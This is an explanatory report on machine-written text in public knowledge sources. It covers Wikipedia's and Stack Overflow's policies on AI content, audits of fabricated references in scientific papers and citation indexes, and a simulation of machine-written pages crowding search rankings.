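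English Wikipedia's rules on machine-written articles have become much stricter since August 2025. The first rule, a speedy-deletion criterion called G15, lets an administrator delete a page without the seven-day discussion if only a language model could plausibly have written it and no person seems to have reasonably reviewed it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes one argument for the change, that people who can quickly generate bogus text create a problem if nobody can delete it as quickly.

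To use G15, an administrator needs to find at least one of three signs:

- The page contains words meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".
- Its references do not exist. One dead link is not enough, because people mistype addresses and old pages disappear.
- Its citations make no sense, such as a paper about a beetle in an article on computer science.

Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing lists many other features of chatbot text, such as inflated claims about a subject's importance, but none of these is enough for speedy deletion. The narrow test protects people who merely write like a chatbot, but it also misses most of the problem that Wiki Education found. Of the 178 articles Wiki Education flagged, about 12 (7%) had fake sources. A page that cites real and relevant works for claims they do not contain would usually not qualify for deletion under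 G15.

On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a broader guideline on writing articles with large language models (Willison, 2025). Under that version, people were not supposed to use the models to generate new articles "from scratch", but the guideline did not cover machine-written sections added to existing articles. Many editors regarded it as a placeholder (Adair, 2026).

Wikipedia's editors replaced their guideline on writing articles with large language models on 20 March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors in which a large majority supported the change. The guideline now prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite content in both new and existing articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint from the debate that reports about language models were overwhelming editors.

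The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The first version of the ban allowed "refinements", but within about a week editors narrowed this to "basic copyedits", the wording quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). According to the information page, basic copyediting covers spelling, punctuation and small repairs such as splitting a long sentence. Anything that requires fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under a separate guideline.

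The museum curator in the earlier example would break the rule by pasting a chatbot's paragraph into Wikipedia, even after checking every line against the minute book, because the ban also covers accurate machine-written text. Editors who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote the text can act without finding a specific false statement in it. Whoever wants to keep the text must show that it meets the rules. This moves the hours of checking from the reviewer to the person who added the text, but some correct paragraphs are lost because nobody defends them.

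Editors still have to establish who or what wrote the text, and style alone is not enough to justify sanctions. According to the page on signs of AI writing, heavy users of language models are about 90% accurate when they judge whether an article is machine-written. If they are that accurate on both human-written and machine-written articles, and 50 of 1,000 new articles are machine-written, they would catch 45 of the 50 but wrongly accuse the writers of 95 others. About two-thirds of their accusations would be mistaken. Under the guideline, editors therefore have to consider the content and the person's recent edits.

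A person's record matters even more under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which was in force by early June 2026. It lets editors undo a series of someone's contributions without reviewing each one. The person must meet one of four conditions:

- an administrator has blocked them for using AI;
- they are inactive, meaning that they have made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days;
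- they admit using AI and agree to a clean-up;
- other editors have reached a consensus on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate.

The contributions must also match, in timing and pattern, edits that other editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. If the person is blocked, they must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and must not have an appeal under way. Edits from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 are very unlikely to qualify. If this person is the only substantial contributor to an article, an editor adds a notice to it, and an uninvolved administrator may delete the article if the notice is still there after five days.

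If an editor has added 400 paragraphs since 2023, and colleagues examine 30 and find that nearly all came from a chatbot, the new rule may let them remove the similar ones without opening hundreds of sources. Anyone can restore a paragraph, but only after reviewing it and its citations. The rule comes closer than speedy deletion to matching the speed at which people can generate text. It works less well against someone who spreads the edits over many accounts, because each account then has a short history.

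Software handles some of the detection. A filter introduced in December 2025 logs edits that may contain machine-written text, and another, added in September 2026, looks for citations that may have come from an AI system. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people by default when they paste text containing traces of a major chatbot. Someone who removes the traces first would not see the warning.

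The German edition adopted its own ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that some opponents thought such a large change should require a two-thirds majority, and others thought the ban left Wikipedia stuck in the past.

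### Wrong answers that looked right on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow relies less on citations. A programmer posts a question, often with code that does not work, and other users post answers. Readers vote the answers up or down, and the person who asked can accept one. They can also run the code, which can be a good independent check on the answer.

Votes on Stack Overflow are an imperfect check on whether an answer is correct. Code can work on the example in the question and fail on other inputs, and many readers vote without running it. An answer that only sounds competent can therefore collect votes.

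Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. They explained that too many answers were wrong, that the wrong ones typically looked as if they might be good, and that they were very easy to produce. As on Wikipedia, checking the text took volunteers more effort than producing it took others, because judging an answer properly requires expertise and time.

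For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Samia Kabir and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to ChatGPT, examined the answers by hand, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They also asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in them 39% of the time. The researchers linked this partly to the answers' thoroughness and polite tone.

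The 52% figure describes a model from 2023, and current models write much better code. Programmers may still miss the errors that remain, because a rarer error in a confident answer is not necessarily easier to spot, but twelve people are too few to give a precise rate.

Enforcing the ban caused a separate dispute. In 2023 the company that runs Stack Overflow told moderators to stop removing answers merely because they suspected AI had written them. It argued that such judgements led to too many false accusations, and it worried about driving away honest contributors. Many moderators, worried that the site would fill with wrong answers, went on strike that June. English Wikipedia now tries to limit both wrong content and false accusations by asking for evidence of AI use beyond writing style.

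Other question-and-answer sites may contain far more machine-written text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a detector-based estimate of roughly 40% for contributions to the general question-and-answer site Quora and the blogging site Medium. A similar method put the share at about 2.5% for posts on the forum site Reddit between January 2022 and July 2024. Reddit's moderators introduced rules on AI-generated text soon after ChatGPT's release, but these figures alone cannot show that the rules caused the difference.

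### Fewer questions in public

Chatbots would have hurt Stack Overflow even if nobody had posted chatbot answers there. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on the site, the exchange stays private. Other programmers can't find the answer, and no expert can correct it if it is wrong.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs tried to measure how much of Stack Overflow's decline ChatGPT caused. They compared the site with Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow was already changing for other reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

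Suppose weekly posts on the comparison forums fell by 10%. If Stack Overflow had followed the same path, its 1,000 weekly posts would have dropped to 900. If it had only 675, it would be 25% below that level, and the researchers would attribute the gap to ChatGPT. Their actual estimate was also 25%, within six months of ChatGPT's release. They consider it a lower bound, partly because some people in Russia and China could still reach ChatGPT.

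The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, activity on Stack Overflow would have followed the same trend as activity on the comparison forums. A policy change or dispute on Stack Overflow alone could break that assumption, but the agreement between quite different comparison forums makes the assumption more plausible. The decline was also larger for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training examples.

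Experienced and inexperienced users reduced their posting by similar amounts, which suggests that the missing posts were not just beginners' questions that others had answered many times. The votes on the remaining posts also hardly changed, although the average quality of those posts should have risen if chatbots had removed only the weak questions.

The fall has since become much steeper. Users posted about 200,000 questions a month at the peak in the mid-2010s and only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. The 25% estimate doesn't measure how much of this longer decline is due to AI. Questions were falling before ChatGPT, many newcomers disliked how readily other users closed their questions, and after 15 years the site already had answers to most common questions. But coding assistants have improved a great deal since the study, so its estimate may well understate their effect today.

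### Whether Wikipedia is losing people too

Wikipedia's losses are smaller, and their cause is less clear. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed AI systems that answer questions directly and people looking for information on social media.

Even the count of human readers is uncertain. The foundation noticed the decline after it improved its software for recognising automated visitors. Much of an apparent surge in traffic in May and June 2025 had come from programs built to look like people. Older figures may include similar programs that the foundation never identified, so some of the decline could reflect better counting.

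In *The Death of Wikipedia?* (2024), Neal Reeves and colleagues compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no fall in the number of edits or editors. Page views and visitors rose, but by less in languages where ChatGPT was available, which is consistent with some people switching to it.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Liang Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles instead of languages. Among new and popular articles, viewing and editing fell more for those similar to what ChatGPT could produce. This is better evidence that AI draws people away, because a general shift to social media would not obviously affect one group of articles more than the other. Both studies cover an early period, when fewer people used chatbots and search engines showed fewer AI answers, so they cannot show how much of the 2025 decline AI caused.

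Many Wikipedia editors start as readers who notice a mistake, so losing readers can make articles worse over time. Someone who gets a museum's date from a chatbot's summary never sees the article's edit button. If fewer readers become editors, each existing volunteer has more text to check.

Chatbots may also make it harder for newcomers to become good reviewers. Wikipedia's newcomers used to learn to judge neutrality and sourcing gradually, by making small edits and seeing what others changed. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models for their Wikipedia work. Experienced editors knew the rules well enough to correct the output, and others generally welcomed their contributions. New editors found it easier to start, but they had to judge whether a polished paragraph was neutral and supported by its sources before they had learned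 how, and other editors often rejected the result. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are.

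## Scientific papers and the citation indexes used to verify them

Under Wikipedia's rules, editors should rely on published sources, and a scientific paper usually looks like one of the safest. It names its authors, has a date and lists the works it relies on, so a reader can trace a claim through earlier research. Researchers now use language models to help write most papers in at least one large field. The clearest damage so far is in the reference lists and the indexes people use to check them.

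*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) covers almost 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central, a free US government archive of biomedical articles. It estimates that 89% of the papers from December 2025 contain AI-written or AI-edited text, up from 52% in 2024 and 19% in 2023.

The researchers tracked 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release, instead of running a detector on each paper. The words included "delves" but also ordinary ones such as "these". In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. Some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so the researchers divided the 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain it, which gives an estimate that 25% of abstracts were AI-assisted. The web studies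 use the same correction for detectors; here the word is the detector and 33% is its false-positive rate. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted abstracts contain "these", and the researchers assumed that all of them do, which makes 25% a minimum.

A large set of words brings the minimum closer to the true share, because nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of them. In simulated data, the method came within two percentage points of the right answer. It is weakest at predicting what people would have written unaided. If authors have picked up the chatbots' vocabulary and would now use "these" in 40% of abstracts without help, the 25% estimate falls to 17%. Some authors also avoid notorious words, which makes the estimate too low.

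Earlier estimates were much lower. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, put the share at more than 10% of all papers published in 2024. He covered every field but counted only the surplus papers containing the marker words, which is like stopping at the 17 points in the example above.

AI assistance is not an error in itself. Holzwarth and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a researcher who asked a chatbot to fix the grammar from one who asked it to write the argument. They estimate AI use in 2025 at 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest, so much of this use is probably help with language. In passages of equal length from December 2025, they found signs of AI in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections, where researchers record what they did.

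### Counting ghost references

Ghost references are easier to count than false claims because a cited work either exists or does not. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

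The researchers first looked for each cited title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to things other than academic works and to correct titles their software had misread. This left 1.54% without a match. They searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

A title that Zhao and colleagues could not find might still belong to a real article in an obscure journal. Such cases existed before ChatGPT, so the researchers used the earlier rate of unmatched titles as a baseline and counted only the excess. If 5 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2022 and 9 in 1,000 had no match in 2025, they would estimate 4 ghost references per 1,000. This method estimates how many references in a collection are fake, but does not show which ones.

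| Collection | Estimated ghost references, August 2025 | Roughly | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 1 in 260 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 1 in 480 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 1 in 50 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 1 in 370 | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central is so large that it accounts for almost two-thirds of the monthly total. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 ghost references for all of 2025, a projection that assumes the trends up to August continued until December.

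The fake references behind these totals are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few junk ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. SSRN has more of the heavily affected papers, with corresponding rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points. A reader will therefore usually find a fake reference among dozens of real ones, in a paper that otherwise looks normal.

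Ghost references were more common in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44), and also in individual papers with more of those signs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of ghost references get past arXiv's moderators and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version.

### Why the audits give different totals

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta also audited PubMed Central in *Fabricated citations* (2026), published in the medical journal *The Lancet*. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), their team at Columbia University and elsewhere found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and for January and most of February 2026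 it was one in 277.

The Columbia team found a similar trend to Zhao and colleagues, but a far lower rate of fabricated references. In the last quarter of 2025, the team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers. It could check about 39 references per paper, so roughly one in 7,700 of the references it checked was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive, one in 370, is about 20 times higher.

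Much of this gap probably comes from which references the Columbia team checked. HealthDay reports that the team included only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that marks an article in the main US index of medical research, and excluded the other 23%. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so it could enter the audit only if a person or a program had attached a real article's identifier to it. Many ghost references must therefore have been excluded. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, instead report that references needed either a PubMed identifier or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article. That rule would still exclude ghost references with neither.

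The Columbia figures are better evidence about individual references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 91% of the references the system classed as fabricated really were. CIDRAP also reports that 2,564 of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the errors are thinly spread. Exceptions included a surgical paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake.

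For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, in the journal *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to analyze a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and *Nature*'s staff checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 remained unclear.

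If the rate of 65 in 4,000 (1.6%) held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The true rate in the sample is probably higher, because the software also flagged a few hundred publications that nobody checked by hand. The rate in other publications is less certain, since small publishers may have fewer resources for checking references.

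The studies also define ghost references differently. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that researchers auditing computing-education papers examined 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated. At one major conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 has the title and venue of a real paper but a completely wrong list of authors. Zhao and colleagues match only titles, so they would have counted it as genuine.

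None of the large audits proves that a language model invented a particular reference. Badalova and Mayr mention other possible causes, including deliberate manipulation and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers. The timing points to AI, since Zhao and colleagues and the Columbia team both see the sharpest rise from mid-2024. The Columbia team links the date to publishing delays of 100 to 200 days. But arXiv papers normally appear within days, so delays cannot explain the rise there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which can generate citations automatically, became common about that time.

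### How a ghost reference gets an index entry

Naddaf and Quill examine a reference that a language model produced in an experiment, titled "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". The first author has published on such treatments, and the two co-authors have published with that person before. The journal is real, the page range is plausible for the volume, and the DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs but does not resolve. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern across arXiv. When the authors named in a ghost reference were real people, they had published 69% more papers than the authors in comparable genuine references. Someone who knows the field is therefore likely to recognise the names.

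Suppose a researcher accepts a suggestion like this one and publishes a paper that cites it. The reference then reaches the software that builds citation indexes. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025), a librarian explains the process:

1. The index collects papers and extracts the reference list from each.
2. It tries to match every reference to a work that it already holds.
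3. It adds up the matches to produce citation counts.

The invented title fails at the second step. An index can ignore such failures, but Google Scholar often creates a new entry from the reference. The entry is labeled "CITATION" and usually has no link to a text, but it has a citation count that can grow. Tay suspects that a title needs to appear in several papers before it gets an entry.

These citation-only entries are useful when researchers cite books that exist only in print or reports that Google's software cannot reach, because the entries show that the work has had some influence. Tay's own blog posts have such entries. But a reader cannot tell from the page whether the missing text exists.

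A later author, or a chatbot helping one, searches for the title and finds an entry with the right names and several citations. Information Matters notes that many researchers assume a paper exists if it appears in Google Scholar. In this case the entry shows only that somebody cited the title. The later author then adds another citation, which creates the same loop as the Brazilian aardvark, with an index in place of the newspaper.

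Tay describes a ghost reference about education policy with 43 citations on Google Scholar. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that had cited it. A paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors complained. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026), education researcher Ben Williamson has also used Google Scholar to trace citations of an article he never wrote.

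Zhao and colleagues measured how often references that match no real publication already appear on Google Scholar because other papers cite them, and found that the rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Maxim Topaz, who led the Columbia audit, says that other papers already cite some of the fakes and that some appear in systematic reviews used in medical care. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so others could still copy most of the fakes.

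Google Scholar matters more than other indexes partly because so many researchers rely on it. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, surveyed academics at ten leading universities. Most said they consider citation counts when evaluating candidates for jobs or promotion, and over 60% of those get the counts mainly from Google Scholar. As a test, the researchers also created a Google Scholar profile for a fictional author and obtained citations for it. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that ghost references also distort measures of influence, because they add nonexistent works and links to the citation network used to calculate those measures.

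OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that match a work in their index, so they do not create entries for ghost references. But if the matching is too loose, the software attaches a ghost reference to a real paper with a similar title, and that paper gains a false citation. Other library software can spread the problem further. Tay describes systems that turn a reference into a catalogue record with a button for requesting the article from another library.

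### Why a widely copied ghost can disappear from the count

Zhao and colleagues' measurement also relies on Google Scholar. In the final step, they accepted a reference if the search engine returned a clear record of the work or consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. This rule avoids rejecting real works that Google has never indexed directly, but it also accepts a nonexistent work once enough authors have copied the reference.

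Suppose 100 papers each cite a different ghost, and no other paper cites any of them. The method counts all 100. A year later, 20 of the ghosts are cited by ten papers each, and the other 80 are still cited by only one. There are now 280 ghost citations, but the method counts only the 80 that nobody has copied. The measured number has fallen by a fifth, although the real number has almost tripled.

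Nobody has shown how large this effect is in practice. The separate measurement of citation-only entries avoids part of the problem, because it tracks titles that other papers have already repeated. Any single entry might be a forgotten printed book, but researchers are unlikely to have started citing far more forgotten books in 2024. Most of the steep rise in these entries is therefore probably ghosts, which suggests that the main estimate misses more of them than it used to.

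The Columbia audit may have the same weakness. CIDRAP reports that the team searched PubMed, Crossref (a register of DOIs), OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of them. If the team counted entries based only on citations in other papers, it would have treated a fabricated reference that had been copied from paper to paper as a real work with the wrong identifier.

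A journal's own archive is a better check because its contents do not depend on how many people have cited a title. For the invented article on mental health, a reader can open volume 18 of the journal and see what is on pages 351 to 378. *Nature*'s staff searched journal archives when other checks failed, but this takes time and is not always conclusive. Some of the 13 publications that they could not resolve cited regional journals in languages other than English.

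### Copied references before chatbots

People were copying references without checking them long before ChatGPT, as repeated misprints show. Two authors working from the original article would be unlikely to type the same wrong page number. Nair describes research in which one misprinted reference appeared 78 times. Most misprints spread very little, but a few spread widely. Copying would produce this pattern, because an error that is already in many papers has more chances to be copied into the next one.

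Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite. Such estimates are based on repeated misprints. If 100 papers misprint a reference in only 20 different ways, about 80 of the authors probably copied the misprint. This doesn't prove that they didn't read the article, since an author can read an article and still paste the reference from somewhere else.

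Works that never existed were also cited. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes a made-up reference that collected nearly 400 citations. It was an example showing authors the publisher Elsevier's preferred format. The article attributes the citations to careless writing and poor quality control, and possibly to a fault in referencing or proofing software.

The education ghost with 43 citations may be another early case. Some papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. But those papers come from poor-quality outlets, so Tay does not fully trust the dates, and he cannot tell whether a person or a model made the first mistake.

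New ghost references now appear much more often. According to Columbia Nursing, the team found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and about 57 in early 2026. This gives authors many more ghosts to copy. Each ghost that a model invents also fits the topic of the paper that first cites it, so it is more useful to the next author than a publisher's formatting example.

### Machine-written papers in Google Scholar

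Google Scholar also indexes whole papers that chatbots appear to have written. For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), Haider, Söderström and colleagues searched for two phrases typical of ChatGPT's replies, including "as of my last knowledge update", and retrieved 227 papers. In 88 of them, the authors had declared their use of AI or had a legitimate reason for including the phrase. The researchers judged the use of AI in the other 139 to be undeclared or deceptive.

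Of those 139 papers, 89 were in journals outside the main academic databases and 19 were in journals inside them. The rest were student papers and working papers. Google Scholar listed the papers among ordinary research and offered no way to limit a search to peer-reviewed work. Many had also spread beyond where they were first published. The researchers found copies of the 27 papers on environmental topics at 56 web addresses, so a retraction by the original journal would leave many copies online.

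The count of 139 shows that such papers reach the index, but not how many there are, because the sample would include only papers whose authors were too careless to delete a chatbot's stock phrases. Searching for telltale wording has probably become less effective since then. According to Gray, authors stopped using several notorious words in spring 2024, soon after researchers publicised them. Holzwarth and colleagues avoid this problem by using a long list of mostly ordinary words, but their method gives a share for a large collection and cannot identify individual fabricated papers.

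Ghost references can also be a clue that a paper was fabricated. CIDRAP reports that the Columbia team found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal with the same two core authors. The papers had 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects ranging from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. The team considers this consistent with a paper mill. Naddaf and Quill write that it is still unclear how much fabricated papers add to the number of ghost references.

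An AI-generated paper has a title, a file and perhaps a DOI, so a reference to it passes any test of whether the work exists, even if nobody ever did the research it describes.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

Topaz and colleagues point out that a reference implies both that the source exists and that it supports the claim. The audits test only whether the source exists. *MuninAI* (2026) describes CiteTracer, a checking framework that treats the two as separate tasks. When a source doesn't support the claim, Tay calls it "citation unfaithfulness", and Wikipedia's editors would say that the sentence fails verification.

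Zhao and colleagues consider citations to real sources that don't support the claim more common than invented titles and much harder to detect. Software can look up a title in a moment, but checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading it. At ten minutes each, checking the 111 million references in their study this way would take more than 9,000 years of full-time work.

In the Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education reviewed, unsupported claims were far more common than fake sources, though the ratio may be quite different for scientific papers. Researchers misrepresented each other's work before chatbots existed, which makes it harder to tell how much AI has added to the problem.

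Even when a fabricated reference is corrected to cite a real paper, that paper may not support the claim it is cited for. Early in 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who studies how to spot fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that he had been cited in a dental journal article about using ChatGPT to estimate dental practices' carbon emissions. He did not recognise the reference. According to Naddaf and Quill, its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named *Nature* as the journal, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the article's authors said that a language model had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. In March the journal changed the reference to cite the real preprint. A lookup can now confirm that the cited work exists, but not whether a preprint on fabricated papers supports the sentence that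 cites it.

Some AI tools for researchers already prevent the model from inventing titles. Tay explains that the model writes only a code for a document the tool has retrieved from a database, and ordinary software then replaces the code with the full reference. The model can still attach the code to a claim the document does not support. If more researchers use such tools, future audits could show fewer ghost references while the number of unsupported claims stays the same.

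## How search engines and chatbots select machine-written sources

A research tool that can cite only documents it has retrieved will not invent a title, but its answers still depend on which documents the search returns. When asked for the museum's founding date, it will probably give the one on whichever page ranks higher, the transcript of the minute book or the attractions page. In a simulation by researchers at the search company Naver, machine-written pages made up a larger share of the top results than of the available pages, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before.

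### From a question to a cited page

A chatbot that searches the web gets from a question to an answer in roughly four steps:

1. The search software finds candidate pages that share words or meaning with the question.
2. It scores the candidates and sorts them.
3. It keeps the top few and adds their text to the question.
4. The language model writes an answer from those pages and links to some of them.

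An ordinary search engine stops at the third step and shows the top pages as links. A page that is not among the top pages cannot affect a chatbot's answer, however accurate it is. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out that at the last step a chatbot may cite a page that only cites the original source, or credit a page with something it does not contain.

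Much search software still ranks pages with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a page higher if it contains words from the question, especially words that are rare in the whole collection. The weight of a word is roughly the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, a town's name that appears on 50 pages has a weight of 9.9, while "museum", which appears on 20,000, has a weight of 3.9.

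In BM25, repeating a word raises a page's score less each time. With a common setting and a page of average length, the first mention counts as 1, the second adds about 0.4, and the total never exceeds 2.2. Mentions count for less on long pages, which contain more words anyway. The score doesn't depend on whether the page is right, so two pages about the museum that differ only in the date get the same score.

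A language model can rank pages by meaning rather than by matching keywords. In a neural retriever, the model turns the question and each page into long lists of numbers, and pages whose numbers are close to the question's score highly. A question about when a museum opened can then match a sentence about when the council founded it. A re-ranker processes the question together with each candidate page, which is slower, so many systems use a quick method to pick about a hundred candidates and a re-ranker to reorder them. Both kinds of model estimate whether a page answers the question without checking whether the answer is correct, so a page with the wrong opening year can rank as high as one with the right year.

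### Twenty extra pages for every question

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions with answers that people have validated. For each question, they fetched ten web pages through Google's search service. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, write 20 more pages per question in the style of content farms, which mass-produce pages to attract search traffic. For each new page, they gave the model a random selection of the ten originals, and it combined them into one article that included their distinctive keywords.

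The researchers added the new pages one at a time and ranked the growing pool with BM25 and, separately, with GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also wrote the answers, and a larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each answer agreed with the known answer.

| Pages added to the ten originals | Share of the pool | Share of the top ten, BM25 | Share of the top ten, language model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
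|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

A neutral ranker would, on average, fill the top ten in proportion to the pool. With 20 added pages and ten originals, the odds that any given place went to an added page would be 2 to 1. Under BM25 they were 81 to 19, or about 4.2 to 1, which is 2.1 times the neutral odds. Added pages were also 2.1 times as likely as originals to reach the top ten, with an average of 8.1 of the 20 added pages (40%) ranking there, compared with 1.9 of the ten originals (19%).

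The language-model ranker favoured the added pages most when the pool was evenly split. It put 7.6 of the ten added pages and only 2.4 of the ten originals in the top ten, so the odds were 3.2 times those of a neutral ranker. With ten more added pages, the number of originals in the top ten fell by only 0.4, and the ratio fell to 2.0. That is slightly below BM25's ratio, although the paper's text describes the language model's share as consistently higher. About two originals per question seem to have ranked high enough to stay in the top ten under this ranker, at least against 20 added pages.

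With only five added pages, the ratios are 1.5 for BM25 and 1.6 for the language model. Five pages can fill at most half of the top ten, so the ratio could not have exceeded 2, and these lower ratios do not necessarily show a weaker preference. BM25 placed 4.3 of the five pages in the top ten on average.

The added machine-written pages made up an even larger share of the citations in the answers than of the rankings. With 20 pages added, they accounted for 87% of the citations under BM25 and 82% under the language-model ranker.

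### Why the answers stayed accurate

The share of correct answers barely moved, a state Yu and colleagues call "deceptively healthy". With 1,000 questions, chance alone could shift the share by a point or two, so most of the differences in the table mean little.

Accuracy held steady because the added pages, which were rewritten from the originals, were correct more often. GPT-5-mini judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the originals. Blending originals probably explains much of the improvement. If five of the ten originals contain the right answer, two picked at random will include at least one of those five 78% of the time. The model writing the new page was therefore often given the right answer, even when some of its sources lacked it.

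Blending cannot add evidence that none of the originals contained. If all ten gave the museum's date as 1897, the 20 new pages would almost certainly repeat it. A reader would then find 30 pages that agree, but would have hardly more reason to believe the date than after reading the first ten. If one original had given 1911 instead, it might have prompted the reader to check the date, but it would have had to compete for one of the two places left to originals. Yu and colleagues do not report how often a page that contradicted the rest dropped out of the top results. Average accuracy can stay level while such pages disappear, because most questions don't depend on them.

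In a separate test, the researchers added pages with deliberately altered facts. The language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out of its top ten, while BM25 included some.

The simulation probably exaggerates the effect on a real search engine somewhat. The instruction to use distinctive keywords gave the added pages an advantage under BM25. Both rankers also used only the text, whereas commercial search engines can use links, which tend to favour sites with less machine-written text. In Bing's results, He and Govindan found a modest share of mostly machine-written sites, which does not suggest that such sites dominate either, though nobody measured the pool of sites Bing chose from.

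Other limits make the result uncertain in both directions. GPT-5-nano wrote, ranked and used the pages, and a larger model from the same family marked the answers. Yu and colleagues chose this stronger model partly to reduce the risk that a model would favour its own output, but models from the same family may still share mistakes. Some of the "original" pages from Google may also have been machine-written, so the true shares may be higher than the table shows.

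### Whether rankers favour machine-written wording

The added pages in the Naver experiment had more correct content and well-chosen keywords, so their success does not show that machine-written wording itself improves ranking. Testing that requires comparing human-written and machine-written passages with the same content.

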